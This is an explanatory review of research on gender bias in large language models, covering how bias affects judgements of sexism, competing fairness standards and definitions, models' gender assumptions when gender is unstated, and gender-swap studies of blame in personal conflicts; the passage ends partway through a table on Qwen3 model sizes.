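# Gender bias in large language models and how it affects judgements of sexism

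## What gender bias means when gender is part of the question

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use LLMs to answer questions, sort social media posts and advise on personal disputes. An LLM has a gender bias when its answers depend on someone's gender in a way they should not. For many tasks, that definition is enough to design a test. Judgements of sexism are harder to test because the gender of the people involved is part of what the model has to judge.

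*Bystander blindspot?* (Dolan, 2024), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a scene from a psychology experiment. A man in a real estate office suggests that he handle a home sale instead of his female colleague, implying that women struggle with the assertiveness a negotiation needs. Suppose the colleague types this into an LLM and asks whether the remark was sexist. A sensible answer has to use the fact that she is a woman, since the remark is about women. The same fact could also bias the answer if the model tends to find more harm in anything that happens to a woman, and a "yes" would look the same in both cases.

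### How a model arrives at a verdict

An LLM splits text into short units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. When the prompt (the text that a user or company gives the model) calls for a yes or no, those two words usually get most of the probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. At 1, the default in many commercial services, it can answer yes and then, a minute later, answer no to the same question. Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025), in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, asked models about each tweet six times and used the share of yes answers as the score. Unlike a single answer, this score can show that yes and no were almost equally likely.

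Bias can enter as early as the training text. In *BeyondGender*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs detected contempt for women in English far better than contempt for men. They suspect that the models' English training text contains too few examples of contempt for men.

Bias can also come from human labels, because developers train and test models on examples that people have sorted by hand. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, had five crowdworkers judge each of 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires about sexism. The majority's judgement differed from the questionnaires' classification on only 21 statements, but most of these expressed either sexism against men or a flattering sort of sexism against women. A model that learns from such labels will tend to have the same blind spots as the people who wrote them.

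Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that more capable models were no better at recognising legitimate differences between groups. They think the likelier influence is post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and behave as they want. The prompt also matters, since in their experiments a model could correctly state that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny any difference once the prompt told it to be fair.

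### Hiring compared with judging sexism

Hiring is the simpler case. When two applicants have the same record and differ only in gender, the employer should treat them alike, so a difference in an LLM's recommendations is evidence of bias. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic on which law or policy restricts discrimination. However, US law lets employers discriminate by gender where a job truly requires it, and outside employment, the US military draft applies only to men.

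Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have built nearly all their fairness tests on the hiring pattern. Of the 37 sets of test questions they reviewed, 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 new questions, and for half of these the right answer distinguishes between groups. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on older tests, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. The scores combine gender with race and religion, so they don't show how bad the problem is for gender alone. Half of the new question sets also depend on values that a reader could reject, such as support for affirmative action.

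Those experiments date from late 2024, but newer models have trouble with the same questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the value-based half. They attribute the trouble to models falling back on an easy rule, treating everyone the same, when faced with the harder question of whether a difference matters and what follows from it. Having the model decide whether the difference mattered before answering beat every alternative method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But giving a model the correct first step sometimes left its final answer no better, or made it worse.

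Gender is relevant to some parts of a judgement about sexism and not to others. Deciding whether a remark demeans women requires considering that it is about women, but the gender of the person reporting it should not affect whether they are believed.

### Three standards of fairness

**The same answer after a gender swap.** A gender-swap test gives a model two versions of a text that differ only in someone's gender and compares the answers. Write each answer as 1 for "sexist" and 0 for "not sexist", or use the model's probability of answering "sexist". Then, over all the pairs:

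*Gender gap = average of (answer for the woman's version − answer for the man's version)*

A gap of 0 meets the standard only on average, because verdict flips (changes of verdict within one pair) cancel out in the formula when they go in opposite directions. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) therefore averages the absolute differences.

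The total share of verdicts that change with gender and the net shift towards one gender are both useful figures. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11,270 stories of personal conflicts and asked whether the narrator was at fault. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the verdict flipped in women's favour in 3,502 of 45,065 comparisons and the other way in 1,326. The verdict therefore changed with gender in 10.7% of comparisons, and the net shift towards women was 4.8%. Some of the flips must be noise, because when GPT-5 mini was given the identical text five times, 7 to 10% of its answers differed from its own majority verdict. But noise should flip verdicts about equally often in each direction, so the imbalance points to gender.

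Changing the woman in the office scene to a man also turns a man's remark about a woman into a man's remark about a man. Sharma and colleagues therefore produced four versions of each story, one for each combination of the two people's genders, using GPT-4o to change the pronouns and the words for family members. They checked 50 rewrites by hand. All 50 conveyed the other person's intended gender, but only 92% conveyed the narrator's.

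A more basic problem is that some pairs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, deserve different answers. For example, "That's so gay" is a familiar insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that rates the two alike is arguably making a mistake. They worked around this by focusing on comments that human raters had found harmless, where they expected fewer such pairs. By the same logic, a gender-swap test is most reliable for remarks that nobody would call sexist in either version.

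**Equal error rates across groups.** This standard concerns mistakes, so it needs a collection of remarks with known right answers. The tester computes two rates for remarks about women, and then the same two for remarks about men:

*Miss rate = sexist remarks the model passed as harmless ÷ all sexist remarks*

*False-alarm rate = harmless remarks the model flagged as sexist ÷ all harmless remarks*

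A model meets the standard, which statisticians call equality of odds, when each rate is the same for both groups. Garg and colleagues point out that a model can meet this standard and completely fail the swap test, or the reverse. Suppose a model labels a remark sexist only if it contains an open insult, whoever the target is. Swapping the gender never changes its answer, so its gender gap is 0. If 80 of 100 sexist remarks about women contain an open insult, but only 40 of 100 about men do, the model misses 20% of the sexist remarks about women and 60% of those about men.

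**Agreement with a stated definition.** Someone writes down what counts as sexist, and the tester counts how often the model's answers match that definition. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) provides 20,000 comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab, labelled this way. Nineteen annotators, all women, were trained to apply written guidelines and set aside their own opinions, and experts settled the disagreements. The method makes clear which answers are correct, but it can hide a bias, since a model may agree with the guidelines 95% of the time and make all its errors about one group. Error rates also need a definition, because counting misses requires first deciding which remarks are sexist.

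### One remark under two definitions

Suppose someone in the real estate office tells a colleague, "You would struggle to close this sale, since you are a woman." The swapped version ends "since you are a man." An LLM answers that the version about a woman is sexist and the one about a man is not.

Kirk and colleagues define sexist content as open or implied abuse directed at women because of their gender. Their guidelines include negative generalisations about women's abilities, so the woman's version counts as sexist. The man's version falls outside the definition, and the model has answered correctly both times.

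Luo and colleagues count prejudice or discrimination based on anyone's gender as sexism. One of their examples is "You should do all the heavy lifting since you are a man". By that definition, both versions of the office remark are sexist, and the model has missed one.

| | Women-only definition | Any-gender definition |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, woman's version | Sexist | Sexist |
| Right answer, man's version | Not sexist | Sexist |
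| Model answers "sexist" for the woman's version only | Both correct | Misses the man's version |
| Model answers "sexist" for both | False alarm on the man's version | Both correct |

With the model's original answers, the gender gap for this pair is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible under either definition. Under the any-gender definition, this gap is a bias, because the miss rate is 0% for the remark about a woman and 100% for the remark about a man. Under the women-only definition, a correct model should produce exactly this gap. The miss rate for remarks about men is also based on very few examples under this definition, because few remarks aimed at men qualify as sexist, though Kirk and colleagues do include some, such as using women's traits to insult a man. A developer who trained the model until the gap disappeared would therefore fix an error under the any-gender definition but create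 one under the women-only definition.

Real collections of labelled comments disagree in this way, and about more than whom to protect. Luo and colleagues relabelled about 4,800 comments from Kirk and colleagues' collection under stricter rules. Kirk and colleagues count the casual use of gendered slurs as sexist, but Luo and colleagues don't when the argument is about misconduct unrelated to gender. The same comment can therefore be labelled sexist in one collection and not sexist in the other.

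### Hostile and benevolent sexism

A definition also has to specify whether a kindly remark can be sexist. Most research on this starts from *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, by the social psychologists Glick and Fiske (1996), which describes sexism as a mixture of two attitudes. Hostile sexism is openly negative towards people because of their gender, usually women. Benevolent sexism sounds favourable but casts women as weak, pure or in need of protection. *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, also by Glick and Fiske, pairs each benevolent attitude with a hostile one: a wish to protect women with a wish to dominate them, idealisation with contempt, and desire for intimacy with sexual hostility.

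In six studies with 2,250 respondents, Glick and Fiske found that people who scored high on hostile sexism tended to score high on benevolent sexism too.

Benevolent sexism is hard to spot largely because observers tend to take it as a sign that a man is less hostile to women. *Flattering to deceive* (Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of this. Women recalled meeting benevolent sexism more often than hostile sexism but protested against it less, because it struck them as warm. Participants judged a man described as high in benevolent sexism to be less hostile and more supportive of equality than they otherwise would.

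The real estate experiment suggests the same thing. Taylor Hall and Lindsay Dhanani showed each of 527 US employees one version of the scene. In the benevolent version the man implied that women struggle with assertiveness, in the hostile one he said bluntly that women could not succeed in sales, and in the neutral one he noted only that his colleague had handled the last sale. According to Dolan, participants judged the hostile remark a worse moral violation and felt more anger at it. This evidence is limited, since a person can recognise a remark as sexist and still consider it less serious.

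Automated systems can also miss sexism phrased as a compliment. They often rely on words associated with overt sexism, as *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) notes, and a compliment contains none of those words. Training examples are also scarce. Backhanded compliments make up only 64 of the 3,398 sexist comments that Kirk and colleagues supplied for training.

An LLM's answers can also follow the benevolent pattern. One form is a victim assumption, a tendency to treat people of one gender as more likely or more seriously harmed victims when nothing in the text supports it. Such an answer sounds sympathetic and insults nobody. Sharma and colleagues warn that tests for toxic or derogatory language may miss it.

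### Whether the definition should be symmetrical

The Oxford English Dictionary, which Samory and colleagues quote, defines sexism as prejudice on the basis of sex, "typically against women". Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the word "typically".

The case for an asymmetric definition rests on power and history. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* adopts a traditional definition of sexism as behaviour that reinforces a social order in which men dominate. Telling a woman that she cannot sell houses repeats a belief that has long kept women out of jobs, while telling a man the same thing is unfair but has no comparable history. Samory and colleagues also observe that institutions do not usually back prejudice against men. Wang and colleagues add that rules which ignore gender make it easy to blame present inequality on innate differences when the real cause is an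 unfair start. Some philosophers, as Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge, go further and hold that the experience of the affected group should decide what sexism is.

The case for treating sexism against men and women alike starts from the individual. If it is wrong to turn a woman down for a task because of her sex, it seems wrong to do the same to a man. In *The Second Sexism*, Benatar argued that even most opponents of sex discrimination do not take discrimination against men seriously. On the standard philosophical accounts summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discrimination must be based on membership in a socially important group, and men are such a group as much as women are. Benatar's critics reply that he equates sexism with sex discrimination, and so assumes what he needs to argue for. In their view, men's disadvantages are not part of a wider pattern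 of domination.

Much of this disagreement is about what "sexism" means. The two versions of the office remark differ in kind if sexism is a feature of a society, but are the same if it is a feature of an act. People on the asymmetric side also have an empirical reason to look for prejudice against men. In *The ambivalence toward men inventory*, Glick and Fiske found that hostile and benevolent attitudes towards men were strongly related to the corresponding attitudes towards women. *Learning to detect sexism* accepts that sexism is mainly directed at women, but argues for reducing prejudice against both sexes, partly because of that link.

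One compromise is to call both remarks sexist but treat the remark about a woman as more serious. A yes-or-no test cannot record that difference. Wang and colleagues do something similar in one of their question sets, where they count an assumption that matches a stereotype as more harmful than one that does not.

The purpose of the judgement may be a better guide than philosophy to which definition of sexism to use. An employer assessing complaints in the United States needs the any-gender definition, because federal law generally forbids sex discrimination whatever the complainant's sex. A platform that wants to measure abuse of women can reasonably use the women-only definition, and a model that applies it correctly will show a large gender gap.

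## Tests of what models assume when gender is not stated

Researchers can test for gender bias with a single text that leaves a person's gender open, rather than comparing two versions. They give the model a task that prompts it to assign a gender, and count how often it chooses each one. The task may be to work out whom a pronoun refers to, describe the author of a sentence, or write a story. Because the text doesn't favor either gender, a consistent preference must come from the model or the wording of the task.

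In principle, leaving gender unstated is the most direct way to test whether a model assumes that victims are women. If a model reads "my manager humiliated a colleague in a meeting" and then calls the colleague "she", it has assumed the colleague's gender. However, most of these tests concern nurses, children's toys and talking bears rather than victims of mistreatment.

### Pronouns and occupations

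Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They wrote 15 such sentences, each pairing a job that English speakers associate with men and one they associate with women. Swapping the two jobs and changing the pronoun gave four versions of each sentence. A model that follows a rule of grammar, such as always picking the subject of the sentence, produces a different pattern of answers across the four versions from a model that follows stereotypes.

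When a pronoun could refer to either person, the models followed gender stereotypes. With "she", they were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job, and with "he" they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. They pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time, although they could recognise it when asked directly. But when the sentence named the doctor as Mary and the nurse as John, they matched the pronoun to the right person 97 to 99% of the time.

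Those models are long out of date, but later ones add gender in a similar way when they rewrite a text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism and as comedy. Where the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", following the stereotype of the job or title. For nouns with no clear stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she". Where the original already had "he" or "she", they got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time.

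Some of the additions gave the narrator a gender. In one text the narrator is upset that Emma has ended their relationship, and Gemini's news version calls Emma "his partner". If a company used one model to summarise complaints and another to assess them, the first could pass on a gender that the complaint never stated.

### Guessing who wrote a phrase

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine companies, all released between April 2025 and June 2026. They used 20 pairs of phrases that imitate a young child's writing, with spelling mistakes. In 17 pairs, one phrase fits a stereotype of girls and the other a stereotype of boys. In one pair, for example, one child's favourite toy is a doll called Molly and the other's is a Superman figure. The other three pairs state the gender and serve as a check.

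For each of the 40 phrases, the researchers asked the model to imagine a possible writer and give a name, an age and a gender. They did this ten times per phrase, each time in a new chat. A girl counted as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. The stereotypical answer is therefore 1 for a feminine phrase and 0 for a masculine one, and the score measures the distance from it:

*Inclusivity index of a phrase = average of |stereotypical answer − model's answer|*

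An index of 0 means that the model gave the stereotypical answer every time, and 1 means that it always gave the opposite.

Both the phrases and the index come from Fulgu and Capraro's *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), which lists the average answer to every phrase. For "I want to be a firefighter wen I grow up!", GPT-4's ten answers averaged 0.8, which is what eight "girl" answers (1) and two "boy" answers (0) would give. The stereotypical answer is "boy", so eight answers would be 1 away from it and two would be 0 away, which makes the index 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. For the matching phrase about becoming a nurse, GPT-4 gave the stereotypical answer, "girl", all ten times, so the index is 0.

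Averaging over the phrases gives two figures for each model. These are the results for the ten newer models:

| Model | Index, feminine phrases | Index, masculine phrases | Departs from the stereotype more often for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | Masculine phrases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | Masculine phrases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | Feminine phrases |
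| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | Feminine phrases |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | Feminine phrases |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | No significant difference |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | No significant difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | No significant difference |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | No significant difference |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | No significant difference |

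Two models gave masculine phrases to girls more often than they gave feminine phrases to boys. Three did the opposite, and Qwen3.6 never gave a masculine phrase to a girl. The other five showed no clear gap.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the least certain, since it is no longer statistically significant when the three check pairs are left out. Running ten tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Under the usual strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only Mistral Small 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would still show a significant gap. The number of biased models is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that models differ is fairly strong because those two lean in opposite directions.

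The gap measures how far a model leans towards one gender overall. Across all 40 phrases, Mistral Small 4's answers average 0.62 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.35, where 0.5 would be an even balance. A model can still stereotype without having a gap. Grok 4.1 Fast has almost no gap because it stereotyped girls and boys about equally. A model that ignored stereotypes and chose girls and boys equally often would score about 0.5 on both kinds of phrase, but every figure in the table is below 0.4.

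The 2024 results looked much more uniform. All three OpenAI models that Fulgu and Capraro tested leaned towards girls. The index for masculine phrases was 0.535 for GPT-3.5, 0.312 for GPT-4 and 0.250 for GPT-4o, while the index for feminine phrases was never above 0.05. By GPT-5.5 the two indices were nearly equal. The newer models do not over-assign girls as a general rule, though the 2024 results made it reasonable to think that LLMs did.

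Fulgu and Capraro attributed their results to post-training, partly because of GPT-3.5's explanations of its answers. One of the check phrases describes a child who drew a self-portrait of a boy, and GPT-3.5 named a female writer for it nine times out of ten. In five of those nine cases, its explanation included "diversity" as a reason. Post-training is a plausible cause, but a model's explanation of its own answer is poor evidence for it. Kotek and colleagues had found in 2023 that models' explanations of their pronoun choices contained false claims about grammar.

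### Stories about workers and animals

Asking a model for a story hides the purpose of the test better than asking it for a gender. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the character's gender from the name. A manual check of 3,000 stories found that the inference was correct 98.8% of the time.

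Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. In the median occupation, fewer than 20% of each model's characters were men, compared with 47% of workers in US labour statistics.

Yet the models kept the stereotypical order of occupations. A model can make most of its lawyers women and still make a much larger share of its nurses women. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most male to most female and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.74 against people's ratings of how male each job seems, and between 0.34 and 0.66 against the real workforce. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce.

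Chen and colleagues also suspect post-training. They point to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before post-training was heavily used, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also far smaller than later models and was trained on different text, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences is the cause.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), which ran 14 small experiments on 12 models, also found a surplus of women. Some of the experiments asked for a character based on an occupation, a personality trait or a motto such as "I am emotional". The project's online report (GenderBench, 2025) lists the surplus as part of its evidence that "LLMs treat women better", but appearing in more stories is not obviously better treatment, particularly if the roles are stereotyped.

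Pikuliak scored each behaviour from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased). The models scored between 0.57 and 0.84 for matching characters to occupational stereotypes. In another experiment, a boy and a girl stay behind to talk to a teacher, and the model has to say who was good at maths, with "undetermined" as one of the options. The models scored between 0.00 and 0.24 on this experiment. GPT-4o scored 0.62 on the first and 0.00 on the second. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and most of the experiments used a single wording, but the score of zero suggests that GPT-4o can avoid gender stereotypes in one setting and rely on them in another.

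Stories about animals reverse the pattern. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a line in which an animal says "I must go to the river" or names another place. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The animal was male in 40.6% of them and female in 2.2%. In the other 57.2%, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. GPT-5.1 made the animal male most often, in 65.2% of its stories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it female most often, in only 3.8%.

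People also favour male animals over female ones, though less heavily than the models do. When 1,327 readers of the data journalism site The Pudding completed almost the same line, in the river version only, 39.8% made the animal male and 13.4% made it female. On that version, the models' figures were 31.6% male and 2.8% female. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesises that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias in ambiguous cases, but outsiders can't check this because the companies keep most of their training methods private.

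GPT-4o was tested in five of these studies, and whether it assumed women or men depended on the task. It assigned masculine phrases to girls and made most workers women. It made animals male 40.2% of the time and female 2.8%. When it rewrote texts for *ProText*, it tended to make people of unknown gender men.

### When the model can decline to guess

The answer options can matter as much as the task. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) used eight children's phrases meant to contain no gender cue. When the models had to choose a gender, clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time and granite-switch 82%, while a third model was close to even. When "can't tell" was an option, most models chose it. The wording of the question also had an effect. One model answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine a writer, but 33% when asked who had most likely written the phrase. The researchers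 did not check with human raters that the phrases were neutral, so a faint cue may explain some of the lean towards "girl".

Models that describe pictures behave similarly but lean towards men. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), when several models could describe an ambiguous image freely, they wrote "the person is arranging flowers". When they had to pick a gender, they called the florist a man 82 to 88% of the time, although 66% of US florists are women.

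A complaints form that makes the model fill in "victim: male or female" will collect guesses that the same model might have left out of a written summary.

### Assumptions about victims

None of the tests so far involves a victim. A direct test would be to have a model retell an account of harassment, assault or partner violence that doesn't state either person's gender, and count how often it calls the victim "she" and the other person "he". No published study appears to have done this. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of chatbots and domestic violence, describes research on LLMs and intimate violence as sparse.

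A few studies come close to testing this. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models in German, includes a request for a short story about a violent person of unstated gender. The request covers only the perpetrator, and one model refused to write the story, which is likely to happen in any test that uses violent material. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) includes couples with gender-neutral names, but it tests how models judge the couples' conflicts. *Gender disparities in LLM-based intimate partner violence detection*, by Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, and *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) both state the victim's gender and swap it.

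There is good reason to expect models to assume that a victim is a woman when gender is not stated. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* notes that psychologists have found people tend to see men as violent and women as vulnerable to harm, and models learn from what people write. But this expectation still needs to be tested, because the tests on workers and animals show that a guess about the direction of a bias can be badly wrong.

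The direct test would also need a benchmark, because the real proportions are far from even. In reported sexual assaults in Canada, about 85% of victims are female and 97% of perpetrators are male, according to *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*. A model that made the victim a woman in 85 of 100 retellings would match those figures, while one that did so in all 100 would overstate the share of female victims.

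Police records are also an imperfect benchmark. In a survey the same paper cites, 30% of Canadian women and 8% of men said someone had sexually assaulted them since the age of 15. If there are about as many women as men, women are 79% of those affected. Neither figure is good evidence about insults at work, where the proportions may be quite different.

The temperature setting complicates the comparison. Suppose a model gives an 85% probability that the victim is a woman. At a temperature of 1, it will write "she" in about 85 of 100 retellings. At 0, it will write "she" every time, because that is the more likely word. The same probability then looks accurate in one test and heavily biased in the other. Even a well-calibrated guess can be wrong about a particular person.

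### How an irrelevant sentence changes the result

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' assumptions about gender stay the same when the surrounding text changes. They gave five freely downloadable models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "BLANK had completed the repair", and the model has to choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. They then added a sentence before it that gives the customer's gender but no information about the mechanic's, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning.

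Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models followed people's stereotypes about the roles. Adding the sentence removed this link except in Llama 3.1 8B, where a weaker link remained when the added pronoun was masculine. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, so these models were more likely to call the mechanic "she" after "her car".

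If the models simply repeated the last pronoun, testers could measure that habit and correct for it. Kumar and colleagues therefore checked whether the answers fitted a simple description, in which each sentence has a fixed leaning and the earlier pronoun pushes it one way or the other. The description failed for between 19% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 52% (Phi-4) of sentence pairs, depending on the model. In those cases the leaning depended on the context, so there was no underlying bias to recover. The share of failures also varied with the order of the options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, it was over a quarter when "he" came first and 3% when "she" did.

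The five models are small by current standards, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare them with people, who might also be swayed by the extra sentence. Still, Bolzoni and Capraro cite the finding to explain why they were not surprised that their ten models disagreed. Bolzoni and Capraro used only one prompt, and another wording might have divided the models differently. Real complaints also mention several people, so if the effect carries over, a passing reference to a female client could change the gender that a model assumes for the person complaining.

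### From an assumed gender to a verdict

A model's assumption about gender affects its verdict only if it would judge the same remark differently for a woman and a man. Suppose a model calls a remark sexist 70% of the time when the target is a woman and 50% of the time when the target is a man. If the complaint doesn't mention the target's gender and the model assumes a woman in 85% of cases, it will call the remark sexist in 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% = 67% of cases. The figure would be 60% if it assumed women and men equally often, so this strong skew towards women raises the rate by seven percentage points.

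The calculation also assumes that the model settles on a gender before it answers, which may not be true. A model has to choose a gender when it writes "she", but it can answer "yes" or "no" without choosing one, and none of these studies tested what happens in that case.

A model's default assumptions about gender can also fail to predict its judgements. GPT-5.5 showed no gender gap on the children's phrases, but when Bolzoni and Capraro asked it about using violence to prevent a catastrophe, it rated abusing a man as far more acceptable than abusing a woman.

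These tests are most relevant to complaints that don't state gender, including those from which someone has deliberately removed it, because models rarely ignore a stated gender. GenderBench suggests deleting names and pronouns to reduce bias in decisions. This hides the real gender from the model, but the model may still assume one.

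## Gender-swap experiments on blame in everyday conflicts

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually mention whether the other person is a man or a woman. A gender-swap test can measure how much that detail changes the answer. Since 2024, researchers have run such tests on quarrels over money, housework, privacy and many other subjects. On average, the models blame men more than women for the same conduct, but the size of the gap varies greatly between studies. The experiment that best separates the two people's roles suggests that the gender of the person affected by the conduct matters more than the gender of the person being judged.

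### Early tests

In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues presented models with disagreements between partners over household and family matters. The models favoured women most, then people whose names could belong to either gender, and men least. This order changed little across topics or between traditional and egalitarian couples. Safety guardrails could reduce the bias.

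In GenderBench's *relationship levy*, a later test module that reuses these scenarios, the model reads about a man and a woman and chooses which of them is more likely to be right. Choosing one person means rejecting the other, so a preference for women and a prejudice against men produce the same answers.

Bajaj, Lei and colleagues avoided the forced choice in *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) by having models judge one story at a time, using paired stories with male and female characters. Sharma and colleagues list this study among the experiments in which swapping gender changed the verdicts.

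*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments across LLMs* (2026) later did the same with single sentences. Researchers took 550 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, and made 26 variants of each by changing pronouns and demographic labels. Models from six families then judged whether each variant was fair. They disfavoured male subjects and favoured non-binary ones.

### Confessions that differ only in gender

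*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, GAMA-Bench, in which the narrator has clearly done something wrong and asks for the model's opinion. The researchers kept gender out of the text until the last step. They first chose the type of conflict, one of three levels of severity and a tone (vulnerable, entitled or aggressive). Several LLMs then wrote matching scenarios with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim, and a different LLM checked each one for hidden gender clues, realism and clear wrongdoing. The scenarios that passed were rewritten as first-person posts by the wrongdoer. After the researchers removed near-duplicates and experts removed odd cases, 1,298 scenarios remained.

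About half of the scenarios involve couples in conflict over financial control, privacy, emotional blackmail, minor violence or interference with a partner's career. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. The public scenarios cover conflicts such as false accusations, workplace bullying and disputes with strangers. They state only the narrator's gender and refer to the other person as "my coworker" or "the driver".

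Ten models answered each version once, in their own words. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and models from several Chinese companies. Gemini 3 Pro then acted as evaluator, scoring every answer on six measures. These are the average differences across the ten models:

| Measure | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Words condemning the narrator | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
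| Words excusing or consoling the narrator | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Severity of the warning, from 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |
| Share of the answer giving the narrator empathy | 9 points higher for women | 4 points higher for women |
| Share of the answer correcting the narrator | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |
| Share of answers that blame the narrator fully | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |

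All ten models fully blamed men more often than women in both kinds of conflict. In intimate conflicts, the gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which fully blamed 76.7% of the men and 39.3% of the women. The gaps tended to be smaller when the misconduct was more serious, but they did not disappear.

In one pair, a truck driver blocks a narrow cliff road and fakes shaking hands so that another driver will reverse. Kimi 2.5 told the female truck driver that this was "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure". It told the male truck driver that the manipulation was a problem and warned him about legal liability. Si and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and some of the contrast could be chance because there is only one answer per version. Chance is unlikely to explain the averages, which cover hundreds of pairs per model.

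### Whether the evaluator created the gap

Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers using a prompt that included the narrator's gender. It was also one of the ten models tested and had a 22-point gap itself. A model that is harsher on men could conceivably classify the same sentence as blame when it is addressed to a man and as advice when addressed to a woman.

Si and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4. The two evaluators agreed on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of 120 comparisons, one for each combination of model, type of conflict and measure. They agreed less on its size. Gemini 3 Pro's own full-blame gap in intimate conflicts rose from 22 points to 36 when GPT-5.4 did the scoring, and the average for the ten models rose from 23 to 27. GPT-5.4 was also among the tested models, so the two evaluators could share a bias.

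A better check came from three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology, who compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the prompts or being told the narrator's gender. Gemini's scores agreed in direction with the majority of volunteers in 83% of pairs for condemning language and 78% for full blame. But unless the researchers edited the answers, a phrase such as "your girlfriend" would have revealed the narrator's gender.

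Si and colleagues report how often the readers agreed with the evaluator, but not the size of the gender gap in the readers' own judgements. The readers and the evaluator disagreed on about a fifth of pairs, so the evaluator's scores may overstate the gap, but the evaluator is unlikely to be its only source. Masking every gendered word before scoring would be an easy way to test the evaluator's effect on the gap.

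### Model size, post-training and reasoning

Si and colleagues also ran the test on seven smaller versions of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns during training. The table shows how many points more often each version fully blamed men:

| Model | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
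|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.6 | 1.5 |
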